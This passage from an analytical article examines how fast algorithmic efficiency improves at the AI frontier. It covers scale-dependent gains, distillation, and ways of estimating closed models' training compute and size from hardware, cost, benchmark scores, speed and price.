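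Epoch AI reports that in the first version of the paper, the advantage was 6.3 times at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating to 10²³ FLOP gave a total saving of over 20,000 times. The revised paper extrapolates only to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, its figure for the compute of a leading run in 2023, and gives a total saving of 3,360 times. The switch from LSTMs to early transformers accounts for a factor of 352. Another factor of 3.7 comes from "Chinchilla" scaling, which is based on DeepMind's 2022 finding that developers had been making models too large for the amount of training data. Everything else contributes a factor of 2.6. The total is equivalent to an improvement of 2.1 times a year, compared with 2.8 for the trend the paper set out to explain.

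If this is right, studies of small models greatly understate how much new algorithms have helped the leading developers. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of algorithmic progress may have cut the compute needed by a factor of only 20, less than the factor of 32 they attribute to better hardware over the same period. Forethought makes a similar comparison using figures from the first version of their paper. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose by a factor of 21,400 for a developer whose compute grew with the frontier, and by a factor of 155 for one that stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

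Developers of frontier and open-weight models already use transformers, so gains measured against LSTMs don't show that the frontier is improving faster today. Byrnes imagines a world that switches to transformers in 2018 and then only scales them up. Efficiency measured against LSTMs would keep rising every year, even though nobody had improved an algorithm since the switch. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models would show progress of 63 per cent a year against LSTMs and none against ordinary transformers.

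A leading developer with ten times Alibaba's compute would have 2.4 times Alibaba's advantage over LSTMs. But if the two companies' compute grows at the same pace, so do their advantages. The leader's methods improve faster only if its researchers keep finding new techniques that work best in large runs, or find more of them than others do.

The evidence that newer techniques save more compute at larger scale is mixed. Forethought cites two studies in which the saving from mixture of experts rises with compute, but their estimates differ widely, with one finding a saving of 7 times at 10²² FLOP and the other 20 times at only 10²⁰ FLOP. Filtering out low-quality training data may become less useful with scale, since a paper that Forethought cites found that it helps small training runs but is counterproductive in large enough ones. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has said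 that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Forethought thinks reinforcement learning is likely to bring larger gains at larger scale, but knows of no study that measures them cleanly.

The extrapolation is also fragile. The LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so estimating the advantage at 10²³ means extending a line by more than five orders of magnitude, and the largest training runs are over a hundred times bigger than that. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two exponents 25 per cent larger or smaller, the total saving ranged from 485 to 35,860, even with the measured result at 10¹⁶ FLOP held fixed. They also acknowledge that few people have studied how to scale LSTMs, so better settings might have narrowed the gap.

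Observational data offer only a rough check. *Algorithmic progress in language models* compared 103 transformers with 127 other models and estimated the transformer's advantage at 7.2 times, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. Most of those models used more compute than the experimental runs did, so the advantage should have been larger. According to Forethought, the first version's extrapolation gives an advantage of 91 times for 2017, the year the transformer appeared. However, the observational estimate treats the advantage as constant, so it may have counted some of the advantage's growth as part of the yearly trend.

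Another objection is that the experiments covered only a handful of innovations. The same commenter who raised Gopher listed techniques from DeepSeek and the Chinese developer Moonshot that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested, and counted more than 40 innovations across the field. One of them, the Muon optimiser, a newer procedure for updating a model's parameters, may by itself halve the compute needed. Because the study deliberately stops in 2023, these omissions don't undermine its account of the earlier period, but they make it a poor guide to progress since then. The experiments also couldn't include anything that a closed developer has kept secret.

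Scale also can't explain all recent progress. Anson Ho noted in Epoch AI's newsletter in early 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data is the more likely reason.

### Research budgets and shared ideas

The leading developers have more compute for research as well as for training. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Ho, compares "compute-rich" developers with "compute-poor" ones that have about a tenth as much. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Most of the compute that AI companies buy goes into experiments, so a developer with a larger budget can test many more ideas, and in larger runs.

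Large tests matter if the best ideas look unimpressive in small ones. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes experiments on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Together, three techniques that already work at small scale reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.5. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs, saved no training compute. Large models later came to depend on it because memory constrains them much more. Researchers who could run only small tests might well have dropped it.

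Tom Davidson, a researcher who has written about how AI could speed up its own development, doubts that this holds anyone back much. He argues that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though few runs are at full frontier scale. Josephson replies that most outside researchers can't afford what leading companies now consider a small experiment, such as one on several hundred H100 chips, which is tiny compared with a full training run. If he is right, leading developers can detect gains that depend on scale without constantly running full-scale tests, but developers with little compute often can't detect them.

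Ho thinks the companies with the most compute probably have the best researchers too. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. After adjusting for the cost of living, the OpenAI and Anthropic salaries are still about twice as high. He also points out that modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google. These inventions are suggestive, but they don't measure how quickly a company's efficiency improves.

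Private data could give frontier models a further advantage. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning. Byrnes takes this spending as a sign that better data raises the performance of the best models. If so, better data by definition also lowers the compute needed for a given capability, at least for companies that own the data. He doesn't know by how much, and no public sample includes the data.

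Leading companies can also use their strongest models for AI research before anyone else has access to them. In April 2026 Ho described the resulting speed-up as perhaps noticeable but not yet game-changing, and expected that to change within a few years. Of all these advantages, this one could most easily widen the gap between the leaders' rate of progress and everyone else's, since better models would speed up the research that produces the next ones.

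A shortage of compute may push developers to find efficiency gains that those with more compute overlook. The final training run of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million hours on H800 chips, according to Josephson, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million hours on the more powerful H100. DeepSeek reduced its compute use with a mixture-of-experts design, a more compact form of attention and lower-precision arithmetic. Ho adds that a company with little compute may be more willing to risk an untested method, because a failed run costs a leading developer many times more.

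DeepSeek published its methods, so its richer competitors could use them too. Josephson notes that the most important methods work best at scale, so those competitors may have gained more from them than DeepSeek did. Ho doubts that developers with little compute innovate faster overall and leans towards thinking they innovate more slowly.

Ideas also spread from leading developers to their competitors, even when the leaders don't publish. Researchers change jobs and talk to each other, and outsiders can reconstruct a method from hints. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several other companies released their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a tenth of Epoch's speculative figure for o1. In biology, a small academic team that knew little more than the outline of AlphaFold 2's design came fairly close to matching the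 DeepMind protein-structure system within seven months of its release.

A developer that copies an idea still has to find out which version of it works and then train a new model, while the leader keeps improving. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use far more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that they can't get most of what they need by copying.

If followers copy leaders' methods after a constant delay, their efficiency rises at the same yearly rate, only later. Epoch AI finds that open models have trailed closed ones by a fairly steady interval, and Ho guesses, with little confidence, that the overall compute gap between Chinese and American developers hasn't changed much either. This is roughly what one would expect if methods were improving at similar speeds on both sides. However, he thinks the compute gap could widen as American companies finish much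 larger data centres.

### Distillation and the missing teacher

For a distilled model, databases normally record only the compute used to train the new model, the student. The student may have needed very little because someone else had already used a great deal of compute to train the stronger model it learned from, the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the training compute.

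More recently, DeepSeek used R1 to train several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens. The table gives the results Epoch AI reports on AIME (competition mathematics), MATH (a broader set of mathematics problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). The compute figures for the student models are rough. They are scaled down from an estimate of 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Qwen2.5-72B in proportion to model size, on the assumption that Alibaba trained every size on the same amount of text.

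| Model | Active parameters | Own training compute (FLOP) | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 4 × 10²⁴ | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 0.8 × 10²⁴ | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
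| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 0.2 × 10²⁴ | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

By the rule of six, the distillation step for the 7-billion-parameter model added under 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a negligible amount. The model scores within five points of R1 on MATH with about a fifth of the compute, so someone fitting a line through MATH scores would see a fivefold saving. But the distilled model couldn't have existed without R1, and including R1's compute brings the total to nearly 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than R1 alone took.

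How much compute distillation saves depends heavily on the test. On AIME and GPQA, the same student scores more than 20 points below R1. Ho estimates that, without distillation, the Qwen models would have needed several times more pre-training compute to reach their GPQA scores, and orders of magnitude more to reach their MATH scores. He guesses, with low confidence, that distillation can reduce the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of abilities. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens, which sets an upper limit on the saving from distillation in that case.

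The faster distillation spreads, the more it inflates a yearly rate. If it saves a factor of 5, and developers went from not using it to all using it over two years, it would multiply the measured gain by about 2.2 in each of those years. Without that effect, MIRI's median catch-up rate of 16 times a year would be only about 7 times a year. These inputs are illustrative, because nobody outside the companies knows how many open-weight models rely on distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens this way, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used for the Qwen models.

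A commenter on Byrnes's essay argued that the effect should fade once everyone distils, because students would then improve only as fast as their teachers. Byrnes replied that a better teacher lets a developer reach the same score with a smaller student. On his view, distillation can keep lowering the compute that students need as long as someone keeps building stronger teachers. Part of the students' apparent efficiency gain would then come from growth in the teachers' compute.

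As Epoch AI points out in its newsletter, distillation reduces the compute needed to reach existing capabilities without extending them, so the saving counts as catch-up progress, not frontier progress. Leading companies also distil their own models, sometimes from teachers they never release, so compute estimates for their smaller products can also omit the teacher's compute. The bias should be much smaller for their largest models, which have no stronger teacher to learn from.

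### Direction and strength of each mechanism

| Mechanism | Frontier progress compared with published rates | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with more compute also have better methods, and the regression ignores this | Faster | The algebra is sound. Gopher is an example, but the overall correlation is unknown. |
| Developers with weaker methods use more compute or data to make up for them | Slower | The algebra is sound and Grok 3 is a plausible example. The ninefold figure is an extreme case. |
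| Efficient developers join or leave the sample | Slower if they join, faster if they leave | The algebra is sound, but the size of the effect is unclear. |
| New methods save more compute in larger runs | Faster, if leading developers keep finding such methods | Good for transformers against LSTMs below 10¹⁷ FLOP. Weak at frontier scale and mixed for newer methods. |
| Leading developers have more experiment compute, talent and private data | Faster | The difference in resources is large. Its effect on yearly efficiency gains is unmeasured. |
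| Scarcity pushes smaller developers towards efficiency | Slower | A few cases, mainly DeepSeek, whose methods richer developers can copy. |
| Ideas spread between developers | About the same, after a delay | Several cases of imitation within months. |
| Reported compute omits the teacher in distillation | Slower than rates from open-weight models | Strong for large savings on particular tests. Weak for the effect on yearly rates. |

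## Reconstructing closed models' training compute and treating efficiency as the remainder

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish how much compute they used to train their models, so outsiders have to estimate it to calculate the rate of algorithmic progress at the frontier. They attribute any capability growth that compute doesn't explain to better methods and data. If they overestimate growth in compute, they underestimate growth in efficiency by the same factor.

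### Chips, time and tokens

When nobody outside the company knows a model's size, the usual starting point is its hardware. Epoch AI multiplies four quantities:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

OpenAI reported about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100 for an image model from 2020. The V100 has a peak speed of 125 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers. Multiplying these figures by the 86,400 seconds in a day and by an assumed utilisation (the share of peak speed that the chips achieve) of 30 per cent gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

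The number format affects the compute estimate because chips run faster with less precise numbers. MedBERT's developers reported training it, a model for medical records, for a week on one chip, but they didn't say which precision they used. The choice of precision alone could change the estimate by a factor of 4.

DeepSeek published the hardware time, parameter count and number of training tokens for its V3 model, so outsiders can estimate its training compute in two ways and compare the results. V3's 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens give 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training. Working backwards from about 2.7 million chip-hours, Epoch AI found a utilisation of only 22 per cent. Someone who knew only the chip-hours and assumed the typical 30 to 50 per cent would have overestimated the compute at 4.4 × 10²⁴ to 7.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, up to 2.2 times the figure from parameters and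 tokens.

Epoch AI therefore prefers to calculate training compute from parameter and token counts. It rarely can for closed models, though outsiders sometimes guess the parameter count from a model's speed and price. A rough guess can be enough to show that some compute totals are unlikely. For example, Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's o4-mini has 10 to 30 billion active parameters. Its training run probably used less than 10²⁵ FLOP, because even at 30 billion, reaching that total would have taken more than 55 trillion tokens, far more than is usual for a model that small.

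Developers' remarks about cost are another source for compute estimates. Dario Amodei wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train", and Epoch AI converted this to an estimate of 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP by assuming a price for chip time. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* reports that Anthropic said Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars and would not count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model. From statements like these, Epoch AI puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. Even with the developer's comments on cost, the highest plausible figure is about nine times the lowest.

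Epoch AI grades its training compute estimates by how much guesswork they involve. The 90 per cent interval is a factor of 3 either way for "confident" estimates, 10 for "likely" and 31 for "speculative". An estimate that requires only a guess at utilisation still counts as confident, while one that relies almost entirely on plausible ranges for hardware and training time is usually speculative.

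The grades are coarse, and each reflects the least certain of a model's compute, size and dataset figures. Epoch AI uses GPT-4 as its example of a speculative entry, but the 90 per cent interval for its compute estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP is much narrower than the grade implies, from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵.

### Compute inferred from benchmark scores

When too little is known about both a closed model's hardware and its size, Epoch AI infers its training compute from its performance. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute is known. It then finds the compute at which the curve reaches the closed model's score, and takes the median across benchmarks. To account for better methods, it fits the curves only to models at least as compute-efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

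This method gave estimates of 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for both Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, 3.8 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4o and 6.4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI tested it by hiding the known compute of some models and estimating it. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.1 to 5. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while the actual figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴.

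DeepSeek-V2 was an unusually efficient model, and the method will overestimate the compute of any such model. The line C = k ln F + b shows why. Suppose the models behind the curves have an efficiency level of b₀. A closed model of capability C then receives the estimate

F̂ = exp((C − b₀)/k)

Its true compute is F = exp((C − b)/k), where b is its own efficiency level. Dividing one by the other gives

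F̂/F = exp((b − b₀)/k)

The right-hand side is the factor by which the closed model is more efficient than the reference models. If Anthropic needed a fifth as much compute as the reference developers, the estimate for its model would be five times too high.

Now suppose a researcher uses F̂ to measure the closed model's efficiency. Subtracting k ln F̂ from C gives b₀, the efficiency the researcher assumed from the reference models, whatever the true value of b. Applying the same curves to closed models from successive years will show no algorithmic progress, because the procedure attributes every gain in capability to extra compute. Refitting the curves each year to new open-weight models doesn't help, because closed developers will then seem to improve exactly as fast as open-weight ones, which is what the researcher wanted to test.

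Epoch AI warns users to exclude these figures from any analysis of benchmarks against compute, and labels them for filtering. In one table of models tested by METR, it leaves the compute column empty for GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus and mentions the benchmark-based figures only in the notes. It also declined to apply the method to Gemini 2.0 Pro, because that model came out later than the others and better algorithms would have made its compute look too high. It excluded reasoning models such as o1 because they use extra compute when answering.

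A benchmark-based estimate can still be informative when compared with an independent one. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the benchmark method gives 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the cost method gives 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The ratio would make Anthropic about 1.3 times as efficient as the reference developers, but both estimates are too rough to support a difference that small.

### o1, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

People often say that DeepSeek-R1 matched o1 with a tenth of the compute. The estimate for R1, 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is fairly solid because it comes from V3's published size and data, plus smaller amounts for later training. Epoch AI calls the estimate for o1, 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a "speculative guesstimate". It assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and added little compute in post-training.

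Epoch AI's central figure for GPT-4o comes from benchmark scores, so the comparison between o1 and R1 is partly circular. If OpenAI's methods for GPT-4o were three times as efficient as the reference models' methods, o1 took only about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and R1 used a third as much. Epoch AI's analysis of OpenAI's spending allows a range of 1 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4o, and adds 1 to 30 per cent for training the reasoning models. At the extremes, o1 took between 2.5 and 16 times as much compute as R1. R1 was also slightly weaker, with an ECI score of 139 against 142 for o1. The tenfold ratio is therefore poor evidence of either developer's efficiency.

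Estimates for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, are even further apart. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) calls it the company's "largest and best model for chat yet" but doesn't say how large it is. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, put its training compute at 10^27.6 FLOP (about 4 × 10²⁷), roughly 60 times Epoch AI's estimate. For large closed models, they used parameter and token estimates from LifeArchitect.ai, which they describe as very uncertain.

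Hardware evidence helps to judge between them. For its spending analysis, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona. It did not convert these figures to FLOP. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, so at 30 to 50 per cent utilisation the training run would have used between 9 × 10²⁵ and 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

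| Basis of the estimate | GPT-4.5's training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Benchmark scores (Epoch AI) | 6.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Chips and time (calculated from Epoch AI's ranges) | 9 × 10²⁵ to 7 × 10²⁶ |
| Parameters and tokens guessed by LifeArchitect.ai (Mertens and colleagues) | 4 × 10²⁷ |

The highest estimate is almost certainly wrong if Epoch AI is even roughly right about the hardware. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at full peak speed for 165 days would perform only 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations, or about twice that with 8-bit numbers. The choice of estimate greatly affects the calculated growth in compute. Mertens and colleagues report that compute at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, but with the hardware range, it grew between about 115-fold and 890-fold. Scaling remained the main source of frontier gains when they repeated their analysis without the LifeArchitect.ai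 estimates.

The benchmark-based figure for GPT-4.5 is probably too low. It is almost the same as Epoch AI's central estimate for GPT-5, 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP (interval 2 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶), but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-4.5 very likely used more. The hardware range is consistent with that. If the true figure is near the middle of the hardware range, at 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, GPT-4.5 got only about a quarter as much out of its compute as the reference models did, at least on these benchmarks.

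The essay explains why OpenAI could release a better model that took less compute. Until 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Then the techniques behind reasoning models made post-training much more productive. The essay roughly estimates that these techniques let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training, though the figure varies by benchmark. In its example, the cost of pre-training falls from $200 million to $20 million, while post-training stays at $2 million.

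OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to GPT-4.5 itself. According to the essay, this would have required more experiments, time and training data than OpenAI had, when Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. The essay predicted that the next generation would return to larger runs.

The comparison covers only the final training runs. Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5, once experiments are included. According to Interconnects, OpenAI had been using GPT-4.5 internally to help train other models. If GPT-5 was one of them, some of its apparent efficiency came from compute OpenAI had already used for GPT-4.5.

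### Subtracting compute growth from capability growth

At the rate of capability growth that Ho and colleagues measured, 0.55 units a year, and with their k of 0.168, effective compute at the frontier grows about 26-fold a year. Dividing by the growth in actual training compute leaves the efficiency gain:

efficiency gain = exp(0.55/k) ÷ growth in training compute

| Yearly growth in hidden training compute | Yearly efficiency gain |
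|---|---|
| 1.55× | 17× |
| 2× | 13× |
| 4.5× | 6× |
| 5× | 5× |
| 10× | 2.6× |

Epoch AI's published evidence supports quite different rows of this table. Its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. That trend follows the models trained with the most compute, which are often not the most capable. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, used more than twice as much compute as GPT-4 but did not clearly beat its best competitors. The Epoch AI essay notes that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. Threefold growth over that period is only 1.55-fold a year.

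The capability trend follows the best models, so a researcher should subtract the compute used to train those models. This favours the upper rows of the table, which give efficiency gains above 10 times a year. But the compute figures for those models are mostly guesses, and the choice of slope affects the estimate just as much. With compute growing 4.5-fold, the highest slope from the LLaMA families gives a gain of 3.5 times a year, and the lowest gives 22 times.

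Spending offers a partial check. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's compute spending was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. Performance per dollar of new AI chips has been rising by about 49 per cent a year. If both companies benefited fully from that, the compute they could buy grew about 4.5-fold a year for OpenAI and 6-fold for Anthropic, which would leave efficiency gains of 6 and 4.4 times a year. However, these budgets also pay for experiments and for serving customers, so a developer can triple its spending without making its final training runs any larger.

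Estimating a growth rate is easier than estimating a level, because a constant error cancels. If outsiders overestimate every OpenAI model's compute by a factor of 3, the estimated ratio between any two models is still right. But if the estimates are 2 times too high one year and 4 times too high the next, the estimated growth factor for compute is twice its true value, and the efficiency gain comes out at half its true value. Switching estimation methods between two models, as in the comparison of GPT-4.5 with GPT-5, can easily cause a change of that size.

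Comparing GPT-4 with GPT-5 covers a longer period, which reduces the effect of errors on the yearly rate. Capability rose from 1.60 to 2.65 in 2.4 years, so effective compute grew about 13.5-fold a year. By Epoch AI's central estimates, training compute grew 1.6-fold a year, which leaves an efficiency gain of about 8-fold a year. Pairing the low end of one compute interval with the high end of the other gives a range of 3.6-fold to 19-fold a year. This range overstates the uncertainty from compute, since both estimates are unlikely to be that wrong in opposite directions, but it leaves out the uncertainty in k.

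### Faster capability growth since 2024

When Ho and colleagues let the trend in capability change once, they found a break in April 2024, with growth of 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after. They were cautious about this result because the method also found accelerations in 38 per cent of simulated datasets that contained none.

Later work supports the finding. Using data on 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. The 90 per cent interval for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times. Epoch AI also found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four capability measures it compared. By November 2026, it estimated growth at 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason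 at length.

Reasoning models may still be responsible for the estimated break, even though it comes months before OpenAI released o1-preview. Epoch AI required the two trend lines to meet at the break, so the fit can only match a sudden jump by starting the steeper line before it. In the comparison of measures, separate lines for reasoning and other models fitted best. Reasoning models had a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

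The remainder method turns a doubling in the rate of capability growth into a much larger change in efficiency, because effective compute depends exponentially on capability. With k at 0.168, capability growth of 0.352 units a year corresponds to 8-fold annual growth in effective compute, and 0.689 units a year corresponds to 60-fold. If training compute grew 5-fold a year throughout, the annual efficiency gain rose from 1.6-fold to 12-fold.

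An increase that large is a reason to doubt the inputs. A gain of 1.6 times a year before 2024 is lower than most other estimates for the period, which suggests that the figure for the slope or for compute growth is wrong. The slope comes from models that don't reason at length and may not hold for reasoning models. If the same increase in compute raises capability about twice as much in reasoning models, so that k is 0.33, effective compute grew no faster after the break than before it. Nobody has published a slope for a closed developer's reasoning models that would settle this.

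Faster growth in compute could also explain the acceleration, but training compute would have had to grow 37-fold a year if efficiency kept growing at its earlier rate. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grew fivefold a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 4 to 6 times. Some of the acceleration must therefore have come from better methods, unless the slope changed or the compute figures miss a great deal.

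### Unreported reinforcement learning

The compute figures often miss reinforcement learning, which the rule of six leaves out. Epoch AI puts reinforcement learning at about 10 per cent of pre-training compute for o3. For Grok 4, a slide from xAI's launch implied 100 per cent, and Epoch AI assumed something between the two.

Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase reinforcement learning compute tenfold every four months. The table shows a run whose pre-training compute stays the same while its reinforcement learning compute grows at that pace from 1 per cent.

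| Months | Reinforcement learning, as a share of pre-training | Total training compute (pre-training = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.01 |
| 4 | 10% | 1.1 |
| 8 | 100% | 2 |
| 12 | 1,000% | 11 |

An outsider who counts only pre-training sees no growth in compute and attributes the entire improvement to better algorithms. This overstates the efficiency gain by a factor of 2 after eight months and about 11 after twelve, so the error doesn't cancel because it grows over time.

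Complete records would fix the accounting, but the rate would still not be a good guide to future progress. According to Epoch AI's essay, tripling post-training compute had become at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. If so, the hundredfold rise in reinforcement learning compute over the first eight months is worth as much as a run with 100 times the pre-training, but only doubles total compute. Under the usual definition, this is a real 50-fold efficiency gain. In the next four months, a tenfold rise multiplies the total by 5.5, so the efficiency gain is less than 2. The large gain was possible only while reinforcement learning was a small part of the total, and Epoch AI expected in September 2025 that such fast growth could last little more than another year.

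Omitted compute alone probably can't explain the acceleration up to mid-2025. If reinforcement learning compute rose from almost nothing to match pre-training within a year, leaving it out would double that year's apparent efficiency gain, but the remainder method shows an increase of more than sevenfold. A one-off gain from a newly productive kind of training could explain much more. If it were a tenfold efficiency gain spread over two years, it would multiply each year's rate by 3.2, and removing it would reduce the rate after the break from 12 times a year to less than 4.

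Less is known about the models released since then. In July 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still Grok 4, from a year earlier. Capability kept rising at the faster pace. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists GPT-6 Astra at 166 on the ECI in September 2026, compared with 150 for GPT-5 thirteen months before. About 24 ECI points correspond to one unit on Ho and colleagues' scale, so with k at 0.168, effective compute grew about 55-fold between the two models. If OpenAI used ten times as much training compute for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5, including reinforcement learning, its methods became 5.5 times as efficient, or 18 times if it used three times as much compute.

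## Inferring size and design from speed, price and memorised facts

Anyone with an account can time a closed model's answers, look up its price and test which facts it has memorised. All three depend partly on how many parameters the model has, which is one of the numbers outsiders need for the rule of six (training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens). Several researchers have therefore tried to estimate size from these measurements. They work out how the measurements relate to size in open-weight models, whose sizes are known, and then apply that relationship to GPT, Claude and Gemini.

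A model's speed and running cost depend mainly on its active parameters, while the number of facts it memorises depends more on its total parameters.

### Speed and price

To generate a token, chips must read the model's active parameters from memory and perform about two operations with each. Eight of Nvidia's H200 chips need at least 5 milliseconds to read 200 billion parameters stored at one byte each, so a user could receive at most about 190 tokens a second. With 400 billion active parameters, the limit would be half that.

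The best-known estimates from speed and price are in Ege Erdil's December 2024 essay for Epoch AI, *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, which put GPT-4o at about 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at about 400 billion. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens a second and charged $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo ran at no more than about 55 tokens a second and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60.

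Erdil modelled how fast and how cheaply H200 chips could run scaled-down versions of GPT-4, assuming each chip costs $3 an hour. A model about an eighth of GPT-4's size matched GPT-4o's speed and price. If GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters, GPT-4o would have roughly 200 billion, though Erdil said this could easily be off by a factor of 2. The estimate also assumes that GPT-4o activates about the same share of its parameters as GPT-4. If OpenAI reduced that share, GPT-4o could have more parameters in total and be just as fast.

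Such estimates are uncertain because outsiders can see the speed and the price but not the profit margin or the number of users served at once. Chips normally serve many users together, because they can read the parameters once for a whole batch of requests. Larger batches make each token cheaper but slow down every user's answer. If a chip costs $3 an hour and tokens sell for $10 per million, the chip breaks even at 83 tokens a second, so eight chips could cover their cost by serving about five users at 125 tokens a second each. If OpenAI charged five times its chip costs, the same eight chips would have to serve about 27 users at that speed, which requires a smaller or more efficient model.

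The estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet depends even more on the assumed profit margin. Anthropic served the model at about 60 tokens a second for $15 per million output tokens. Erdil thought that a very well-optimised system might run even the original GPT-4 at that speed and price without losing money. The estimate of 400 billion parameters therefore relies on assuming that Anthropic charged well above cost, and on the observation that Sonnet hardly slowed down on long prompts.

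When competing companies host the same open-weight model, its speed can vary widely even though its size does not change. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that in late 2025, choosing among hosts for each request made DeepSeek-V3.2 about 90 per cent faster on average than DeepSeek's own service. Someone who inferred size from speed could have mistaken the two services for models of quite different sizes. Prices for a given model varied less between hosts, but models with similar numbers of active parameters still sold at different prices.

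Premoli, Foà and Bertolotti, in *Estimating the Scale of Closed-Source Large Language Models from API Pricing*, tried to infer size from price alone. They used price data from April 2026 to fit curves to the parameter counts and input prices of models of known size. The curves explain 45 to 58 per cent of the variation, depending on the year. When applied to closed models, the curves give estimates of 46 trillion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6 (range 14 to 150 trillion) and about 145,000 trillion for GPT-5.2 Pro.

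Premoli and colleagues call the GPT-5.2 Pro figure likely inaccurate, since no other model in their data was nearly as expensive. Part of the problem is that price rises more slowly than size on their curves, so converting a price into a size magnifies any difference in margin. On the 2026 curve, a model that costs twice as much is estimated to be four times as large. The 2025 curve is steeper, so it makes GPT-5.2 Pro, at 12 times the price of GPT-5.2, about 1,900 times as large. GPT-5.2 is estimated at 74 trillion parameters and the more expensive GPT-5.4 at only 11 trillion because they were released in different years and fall on different curves.

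Hosts of an open-weight model also compete to sell the same product, while OpenAI alone sets the price of GPT-5.2 Pro. A curve fitted mostly to open-weight models will therefore overestimate GPT-5.2 Pro's size, because it treats much of OpenAI's margin as extra parameters. The curve will also go out of date quickly, since the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, according to *The Price of Progress* (2025).

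### Memorised facts

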